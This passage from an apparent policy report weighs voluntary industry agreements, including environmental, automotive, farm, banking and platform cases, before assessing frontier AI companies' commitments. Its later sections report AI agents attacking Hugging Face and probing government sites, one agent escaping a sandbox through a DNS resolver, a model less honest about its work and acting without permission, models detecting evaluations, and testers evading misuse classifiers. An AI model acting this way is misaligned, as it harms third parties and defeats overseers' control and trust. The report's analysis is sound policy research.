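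The most skeptical result came a few years later. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Only 126 had made their own commitment. Releases at those 126 fell by 46.3% between 1991 and 1995, against 42.8% at the other 1,908. After adjusting for differences between the facilities, Vidovic and Khanna found no sign that a facility's commitment had reduced its pollution.

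This design deals with one kind of selection, but the 1,908 facilities belonged to companies that had also made a promise. A head office may have pushed all its plants to do better, and the comparison would miss that effect. The gap is also much wider in the EPA's full data on participating companies, which include privately owned ones. There, facilities with their own commitment cut releases by 52.3% and the others by 39.5%.

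In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) reached the opposite conclusion using data on individual facilities, including those of companies outside the program. They found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than nonparticipants, and that studies of whole companies had obscured this difference.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) later examined how the plants cut their pollution. It followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, well after the program ended in 1995. While the program ran, plants of participating companies were more likely both to avoid producing waste and to recycle, burn or treat what they did produce. Only the second effect lasted, and the plants moved towards treatment, which the EPA ranked last among these methods. The EPA had set a numerical goal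 and let companies choose how to meet it, and they appear to have favored methods that were easy to keep using.

On balance, the program probably reduced pollution a little. The careful studies disagree about whether it had any effect, and Harrison's 11% is a reasonable upper limit. Even a small reduction may have justified sending a few thousand letters and some certificates. But an official who quoted the 55% figure to argue against a new pollution law would have overstated the program's effect at least fivefold.

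### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, did worse. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after a series of accidents had ruined the industry's reputation. The worst was the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association required members to adopt the program's codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. The program was pure self-regulation, so it gives some idea of what companies do when the government isn't checking whether they keep a particular promise.

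The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, a member could still report large reductions that the program had not caused.

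When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left partway through, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the program did harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

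Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with selection more directly by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to help predict whether it would join. In their example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join without directly changing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, while pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year. An earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and focused on pollution relative to plant size, mostly found no difference. The size of the harm is therefore doubtful, but neither version found a benefit on average.

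King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American nuclear companies set up to police themselves. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also pass its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one case.

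According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the chemical industry later responded to researchers' criticism by adding outside verification and a system for dealing with members that fell short, and newer studies suggest that these changes helped. Some of that evidence comes from the same researchers, so an independent check would be useful.

### Two promises from carmakers

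In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008. That was roughly a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The Commission had said it would consider legislation if the industry failed.

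The European companies met an interim target for 2003 early, partly because buyers were switching to diesel cars. Progress then slowed, and in 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the goal and proposed a law. New cars in the EU still averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. The industry had delivered around 70% of the promised cut, and some of that would have happened anyway, because fuel prices and national car taxes were also pushing buyers towards efficient cars.

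The law that followed allows something close to Harrison's third test. A 2009 regulation set a fleet-wide target of 130 grams, gave each manufacturer its own target, and imposed a fine for every gram above the limit. The average fell to about 127 grams by 2013, two years before the rule applied in full. It had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year under the pledge, and it fell by more than 5 grams a year after 2008.

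However, that comparison makes the regulation look more effective than it was. The financial crisis also led people to buy smaller cars. More importantly, both sets of figures come from laboratory tests, and manufacturers got better at doing well in them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real emissions were about 8% higher than the official figures in 2001 and about 38% higher in 2013. These estimates, applied to the official averages, imply that emissions on the road fell only from about 184 grams to 175 over those 12 years. A binding rule evidently doesn't prevent companies from gaming a poor measure, and may give them more reason to.

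The American pledge on automatic emergency braking went better. These systems apply the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make them standard on virtually all light vehicles by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The regulator estimated that the pledge would make the systems standard three years sooner than a formal rule could.

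The two bodies published a table of each manufacturer's progress every year, so slow companies could see how they compared with their competitors. In the first count, for 2017 models, only four of the 20 had fitted the brakes to more than half of their vehicles. By late 2023, the institute reported that all 20 had fulfilled the pledge for light vehicles, with the brakes fitted to at least 95% of those they made. Its own research has found that the technology prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes.

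It is harder to say how many of these cars would have had the brakes anyway. Some manufacturers were already installing them, and the institute gave better safety ratings to cars that had them. The pledge probably mattered most for cheaper models and for companies that had been slower to install them.

The manufacturers had also agreed to a low standard. A system could qualify by slowing the car 10 miles per hour in a single track test at 12 or 25 miles per hour. Consumer groups had asked the regulator for a binding rule two months before the pledge, and they objected that a voluntary standard would be weak and impossible to enforce. The groups were wrong to expect that companies would ignore the pledge, but they had a point that the standard was weak. In April 2024 the regulator issued a much stricter rule. By 2029, cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per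 hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The industry's trade group challenged the rule in court.

### Antibiotics on farms

American farmers have long given antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, which helps bacteria become resistant to drugs that people also need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on the use of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed in 1977, never acted on them, and withdrew the proposals in 2011. In 2013 it instead asked the makers of antibiotics that are important in human medicine to stop labeling them for growth promotion and to put the remaining uses in feed and water under a veterinarian's supervision.

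The agency chose well in asking the drugs' manufacturers rather than farmers. The drugs went to a very large number of farms, but only 26 companies held the relevant approvals, and all of them agreed within about six months. Once a company had voluntarily removed growth promotion from a drug's label, farmers could no longer legally put the drug in feed for that purpose.

The changes took effect in January 2017. Sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the campaign group Farm Forward. The timing suggests that the FDA's request caused the drop.

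Other pressures also contributed to the decline. Sales had already dropped by about 14% the year before the changes took effect, though some farms may have been preparing for them. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024* partly credits food companies, which cut back after a public outcry. The differences between species support this. Since 2016, sales relative to the animals' weight have fallen by 55% for chickens, but only by 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs. The FDA's request applied to all three, but large chicken producers and restaurant chains had also made public promises about antibiotics.

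The improvement then stopped. Sales rose by 4% in 2022 (FDA, 2023) and fell by 2% in 2023, to 37% below the 2015 peak (FDA, 2024). According to the FDA, they rose by 16% in 2024, to 27% below the peak. That increase reversed more than a quarter of the reduction since 2015.

Nobody has fully explained the jump in sales. According to *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), an analysis by the campaign group EWG, American meat production rose by less than 1%, so a larger number of animals does not explain it. The FDA notes that sales depend partly on animal health and that farmers may not use everything they buy. Sales for turkeys reached 255 milligrams per kilogram of animal, the highest level in the agency's weight-adjusted data and 14% above 2016. A wave of disease could account for some of this, and another year of data would help show whether the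 rise will last.

The request also left a large gap, because farmers may still give the same drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease. Farm Forward reports that more than 100 antibiotics for use in feed had no defined limit on how long farmers could give them. The FDA has asked the companies to add limits, again voluntarily. *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026) reports that more than 60 organizations petitioned the agency in June 2026 to withdraw its approval of preventive uses. If the agency tries to do so, it will be asking the drug companies to give up uses worth much more to them than growth promotion was. Zoetis, one of the largest, said in 2013 that it did not expect the original request to affect its revenue significantly.

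### Risky loans and the banks

Bank supervisors have more power over individual companies than any other officials in these cases. They examine a large bank continuously, see its confidential records and can cause it trouble in many ways. In March 2013 three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, published non-binding guidance on leveraged lending, which is lending to companies that already have heavy debts, often to pay for a buyout. The regulators expressed concern about loans that took a borrower's total debt above six times its yearly earnings.

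Published guidance like this is soft law, but examiners applied it privately, one bank at a time, which is closer to informal pressure. The guidance had little visible effect for more than a year. Banks were unsure whether the regulators meant the six-times figure as a limit or a general warning, and each had reason to fear losing business to a rival that read it more loosely. In November 2014 the regulators made their expectations much clearer by publishing answers to common questions.

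Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the largest and most closely supervised banks with smaller banks and nonbank lenders. The large banks cut their leveraged lending, but only after the clarification. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the clarification caused the cut, because a general fall in demand for such loans would have affected the other lenders too.

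Other lenders took over much of the business. Kim, Plosser and Santos found that lenders outside the banking system expanded their leveraged lending as the large banks withdrew. These lenders also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. The researchers saw no sign that these lenders had looser standards, so the loans may have been no worse. Still, it isn't clear that the guidance achieved the regulators' aim of making the financial system safer.

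In December 2025 two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance. They argued that it had been too restrictive and that banks' compliance with it had pushed lending beyond the reach of supervision.

### Hate speech on online platforms

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review the majority of valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. Other companies, including Instagram and TikTok, joined later. To check on them, the Commission had civil society groups and public bodies across the EU report posts that they considered illegal and record how the companies responded.

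| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The improvement in the first three rounds is too large to dismiss as chance. The first round had only about 600 reports, but later ones mostly had between 2,500 and 4,500. Publishing results by company probably helped. In the second round, Facebook and YouTube removed about two-thirds of the posts while Twitter removed only 37%, which gave the Commission an obvious company to press.

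However, the code was only one of the pressures on the platforms. In June 2017 Germany passed a law, fully applicable from January 2018, with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that repeatedly failed to deal with illegal posts. The Commission was also warning that it might propose legislation. Every large platform in the EU faced these pressures at once, so there is no comparison group that would let anyone separate the effect of the code from that of the German law.

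Performance later slipped. New companies had joined by then, so the rounds are not strictly comparable, and the pandemic disrupted content moderation in 2020 and 2021. Another possible reason is that the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms, in December 2020. After that, good results under the code could no longer persuade the EU to do without a law. The figures are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

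A higher removal rate is also not always better. The groups that reported the posts decided what counted as illegal, so a platform that removed everything they reported would score 100% even if some of the posts were lawful. Critics of the code worried about this because users could not easily challenge the removal of a lawful post when the platform had formally made the decision itself. The monitoring measured how quickly companies complied with reports and provided little evidence of whether their decisions were correct.

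In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act. The companies now promise to assess at least two-thirds of the monitors' reports within 24 hours. This commitment is firmer than the old one, but in 2020 the companies assessed 90% of reports within that time.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions recur in the cases that went well: few companies, a measurable target, a credible threat and little room for the activity to move elsewhere. The list is a rough guide, because it comes from a handful of programs that researchers happened to be able to study, and most of the cases met some conditions but not others.

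Informal pressure works better when there are few companies, because officials can talk to each one and notice who is lagging. The FDA needed 26 agreements and the car safety regulator needed 20, while the EPA wrote to thousands of companies and most ignored it. But European carmakers were also few, and they missed their target. Their association had promised on behalf of all its members without dividing up the work, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the effort to others. This is the free-rider problem in Dawson and Segerson's model. Success seems to depend on whether officials can hold each company to its own share, which is easier when there are fewer of them.

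A measurable target lets outsiders see whether a company has kept its word. The braking pledge had one from the start. The lending guidance acquired something close to one in November 2014, and the large banks changed their behavior soon afterwards. Responsible Care had none for pollution, and its members did no better than other companies. However, companies may aim at the measure instead of its purpose, as carmakers did with laboratory tests. A regulator can guard against this by changing the test regularly or checking the results in real use, but a voluntary agreement rarely gives it the right to do either.

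The evidence on threats only partly fits the theory. Nuclear operators, large banks and online platforms all faced officials who could hurt them, and all changed their behavior. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two-thirds of companies named the chance to avoid or delay regulation as the most important benefit of a voluntary agreement. But the FDA got what it wanted after failing for more than 30 years to carry out its earlier proposals, so companies can't have feared it much. Accepting its request cost them little. Emergency brakes also cost little, and carmakers could advertise them. By contrast, meeting the 140-gram target might have required a European carmaker to sell fewer of its most profitable models.

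Cost may therefore explain as much of the compliance as the four conditions do. Officials who rely on requests will tend to ask for things that companies can accept, so they will get a good rate of compliance with modest demands. Harder demands may meet resistance, as in 2024, when companies that had kept an easy promise on braking fought a stricter rule.

Officials most often overlook the last condition, because a company can comply fully while the problem moves elsewhere. Leveraged loans went to other lenders. Farmers who could no longer buy antibiotics for growth could still buy the same drugs to prevent disease. By contrast, the 20 companies in the braking pledge sold nearly every new car in the United States, so buyers had almost no alternatives.

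Frontier AI has few leading companies, which makes informal requests practical, but users can switch products more easily. If officials persuade an American developer to restrict a model, some of its users can move to open models, which the White House's August framework doesn't cover. How much this matters depends on how far behind open models are. If no open model will match the restricted one for several months, even a delay of a few weeks can be useful, because defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the restricted model finds. If the gap is only a few weeks, the request may do little more than move customers to a competitor.

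## Whether AI companies have done what they agreed to do

Frontier developers have been making promises to governments since 2023, and outsiders can now check some of them. The two largest sets are the commitments that the White House secured in 2023 and those that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set provided for inspections or penalties, so most of what the public knows about compliance comes from documents that the companies chose to publish.

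### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems.

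Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 judgments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers made each judgment separately and agreed on 363 of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

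The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, got 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored well above the September group, probably because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, their existing practices were closer to the commitments. Studies of the 33/50 program had the same selection problem.

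Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated audio and images, at 92.2%, but those without models that generate audio or images got these points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%. Reporting a model's capabilities also advertises it, and all 16 companies had done so.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, and only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding people who report flaws, and half scored zero. These low scores are odd, because a reward can't attract reports unless the company advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access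 to their models.

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. Companies have the best reason to withhold details about security, since these might help a thief, but at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

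The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn a point for writing that it restricted access to its weights, whether or not the restriction worked. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

The July 2023 text covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its new models counted. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whichever version applied. This makes the comparison fairer, but some companies lost points for things they had arguably never promised.

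The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Some of the leading companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before they signed. A 53% average is disappointing for promises made at the White House, but the effect of the promises could be much smaller than that score suggests, or larger if companies did useful work they never published.

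### The Seoul frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Their main promise, which is easy to check, was to publish frameworks explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do if they found any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the February deadline, which left eight signatories without one.

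The contents vary a good deal.

| Element | Frameworks containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for revising the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
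| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies explained how they would change their frameworks, but only eight described when they would stop developing a model. The counts include both firm and loose wording. xAI, for example, described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere is counted too, although its framework is mostly about malware, child exploitation and biased or insecure outputs rather than catastrophes.

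One of those eight, Anthropic, has since weakened its promise. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had careless competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and by 2026 it was closer to having to act on that promise.

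On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so OpenAI slowed work on Astra and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on September 3 with stronger protections.

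This is the clearest case of a Seoul-style framework working as intended. OpenAI had described the threshold in advance, disclosed that a model might have crossed it, and accepted a delay. But OpenAI decided for itself when the new protections were good enough.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework less than two weeks after the Astra announcement. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover more of the training process, so it may be stricter, but outsiders will have to compare the two texts line by line to find out.

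### What government testers have changed

The companies' promise to let governments test their models is the one most directly connected to informal pressure, because officials asked for it. Most companies failed to provide access in early 2024, and access has clearly improved since then. It is harder to show that testing has made released models safer.

The best published examples date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf. A hacker could have combined them with another attack to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but CAISI had found them after the product's release.

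Other fixes probably did come before a release. In May 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, the British institute began trying to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering changes. Government testers also found a way to disguise harmful requests from early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique.

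These examples show that government experts can find serious flaws that a developer has missed. But the companies chose which examples to describe, and neither government publishes a list of what its testers found, when they reported it and whether the company fixed it before launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings developers ignored. Private testers might have found some of the same flaws.

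In 2026, testers also helped to detect incidents. OpenAI credited the British institute with identifying, investigating and reporting activity during its evaluations of the company's models. In a separate case, Irregular, a private evaluator, notified OpenAI on July 29 that a configuration error had connected OpenAI's models to the public internet during tests in which Irregular had told them they had no internet access. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real internet domain. Testing can therefore create risks, and governments that request more of it should also ask how testers isolate the models.

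Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. A good result from CAISI is less reassuring if the model detected the test. This matters more when testing whether a model will deceive its users than when looking for software flaws, which testers can demonstrate directly.

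### OpenAI's training pauses

In autumn 2026, the two leading developers held back models or training without any published order. Each company had a safety reason for its decision, and outside pressure may also have influenced it, so neither decision is clear evidence that the pressure worked.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in late July, after discovering on July 20 that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the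 computing needed for the monitored activity.

The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and stopped training its most advanced models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), the company promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

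By then OpenAI was under pressure from several directions:

- Lawmakers and technical experts wanted AI companies to slow down, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported.
- OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and it had warned the agencies involved.
- Earlier that week, the research firm Transluce had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.
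- Employees had resigned, and former researchers' warnings had spread widely, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Trump, however, told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If officials did privately ask for the training pause, their request contradicted his public position.

OpenAI may also have paused some training to free chips for paying customers. Earlier in September, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many people were using Astra. Records of how OpenAI used those chips during the pause would help test this explanation.

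OpenAI announced its two-week July pause on August 18, after the pause had ended. The timing is useful evidence about the company's motives because a pause does little for a company's reputation while the public doesn't know about it. OpenAI could still have used the pause to reassure officials in private, and its correspondence with them from late July might show whether it did.

The end of the second pause also fits the safety explanation. OpenAI resumed training after four weeks, having tightened its security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These changes address the kind of failure the company had described. But OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met that condition. A report from an outside tester who had tried to repeat the escape would be much stronger evidence.

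The September 20 escape probably caused the pause, and outside attention may have made it broader or more public. Internal records would support this if they showed that OpenAI decided to pause before it heard about Transluce's findings. If the company decided only after learning that outsiders were about to expose its agents, that would suggest fear of publicity played a larger part.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the White House meeting

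On September 28, three days after announcing the training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House the next day with other AI executives.

OpenAI gave a fairly specific reason for scrapping the release. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing long tasks, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product.

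News organizations disagreed about how much OpenAI was giving up. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reported that the company would not release the model. A company gives up more by cancelling a model than by postponing it, though it gives up much less if a better one is nearly ready.

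OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, so it had to make a decision at about the time of the AI safety meeting anyway. That makes the date less suspicious than it looks, although withholding a model on the eve of such a meeting is a good way to appear responsible. The president was unlikely to be impressed, since he promised on the day of the meeting that the government would neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails". Congress, customers and investors were more likely to be impressed, especially since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

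Comparing the test results of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra would help to separate these explanations, as would knowing when researchers first raised their concerns and when managers acted on them. If GPT-6.1 did much worse on honesty and on staying within its instructions, OpenAI had a good reason to hold it back regardless of the White House meeting. If managers knew about the results for weeks and cancelled the release only when the meeting approached, the meeting probably influenced the decision.

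OpenAI's later conduct can also help test its stated reason, which becomes more believable if the company applies the same standard to its next models when no meeting is near. Releasing a model with similar faults a few months later would cast doubt on that reason.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that the company was delaying the public release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it. Researchers would have six more weeks to strengthen the model's protections, and Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

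*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company delayed the model because, without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse it and it was more likely to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for a model this capable.

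Anthropic also had political reasons to act. Voters had turned against AI and data centers in the midterm elections less than a month earlier. Democrats had won a majority in the House, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already called AI regulation a top priority. Anthropic wanted a say in that legislation. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that a federal center could be given the power to decide when developers must pause training. A company that has just accepted a delay is more persuasive when it asks Congress for mandatory pauses.

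Amodei openly wanted to influence others. The essay described a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market-like forces to spread them through the industry. By the company's own account, safety was not the only purpose of its conduct, though this does not make the stated safety problem any less real.

Comparing August with November is inconclusive because both the model and the politics had changed. The restriction on employees may be more informative, because limiting a model inside the company slows its own researchers, and the public would hardly have noticed if Anthropic had skipped it. If records show that the restriction began before the election, a political explanation would be less likely.

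Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, so they may be able to see whether the classifiers were below standard. If the classifiers still fail in January and Anthropic delays again, when fewer people are paying attention, safety will look like the main cause. Outsiders will have learned very little if Anthropic releases the model after exactly six weeks without publishing results.

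The news reports on OpenAI's September decisions and Anthropic's delay don't mention an official request, whereas the reports on GPT-5.6 in June did. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. These delays may show that companies respond to incidents, public opinion and the prospect of new laws. They should not count as successes for informal pressure without evidence that officials asked for them.

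### Which promises can outsiders rely on?

The next large set of promises came at the White House meeting on September 29, when Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it.

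Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee, but judging whether its controls are "robust" will be much harder because, under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. Some signatories had already taken some of these steps, so even full compliance might change little.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | Does keeping it depend on rivals? | Who can change it |
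|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public reports and rewards for finding flaws, but little about security | Slightly | The company |
| Publishing a safety framework | Whether it exists and what it contains | Slightly | The company |
| Halting development at a threshold | The wording, but usually not the full test results | Heavily | The company |
| Giving government testers access | That an agreement exists, plus selected findings | Partly | Either side can end it |
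| Anthropic's undertakings of June 2026 | Little, though officials can see more | Partly | The company, but at the risk of renewed export controls |
| The September accord | Whether the auditor and the committee exist | Partly | The company |

Promises to stop development are the most valuable of these and the hardest to rely on. A company gives up the most by keeping such a promise when a competitor is close behind, which is also when the company is most likely to be taking risks. In September, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival labs, which would reduce this problem. But a joint pause would probably need outside monitors at every participating company, because training happens inside private data centers.

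A company can rewrite most of the other promises on its own. It could limit itself by announcing any weaker version some months before it takes effect and applying the old version to every model already in testing. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to defend its February change before benefiting from it. The rule would be voluntary, but violations would be easy to see.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal, fit each company's role in the industry and let the public verify the results, for example through a report after six months. Government testing would be a good place to start. With each new model, a developer could publish the date testers got access, how many serious flaws they reported and how many it fixed before release, without revealing how any attack works. The yearly table that accompanied the carmakers' braking pledge was about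 as simple.

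## What the public and legislatures cannot see or check

A developer can publish what government testers found in its models, but only the government can give a full account of what officials asked for and why. The US government has mostly declined to give one. The White House had not published its August review framework when CBS News reported on it in September, and on October 30 the government refused to release any part of it.

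The refusal came in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the agencies found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They did describe each record, and the descriptions are informative:

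- One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24. The government cites it as the record that covers the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, dated June 25 to September 17. They identify the "trusted partners" who could use a covered model before its release.

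Officials put some decisions in writing, and they were still clearing early users in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

Officials have been more open about the separate accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September. On December 3 they and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

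### Seven gaps

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, the day a White House official said the framework was complete. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they support action against dangerous models but ask nine questions about how officials decide. Their questions and the lawsuit point to seven gaps.

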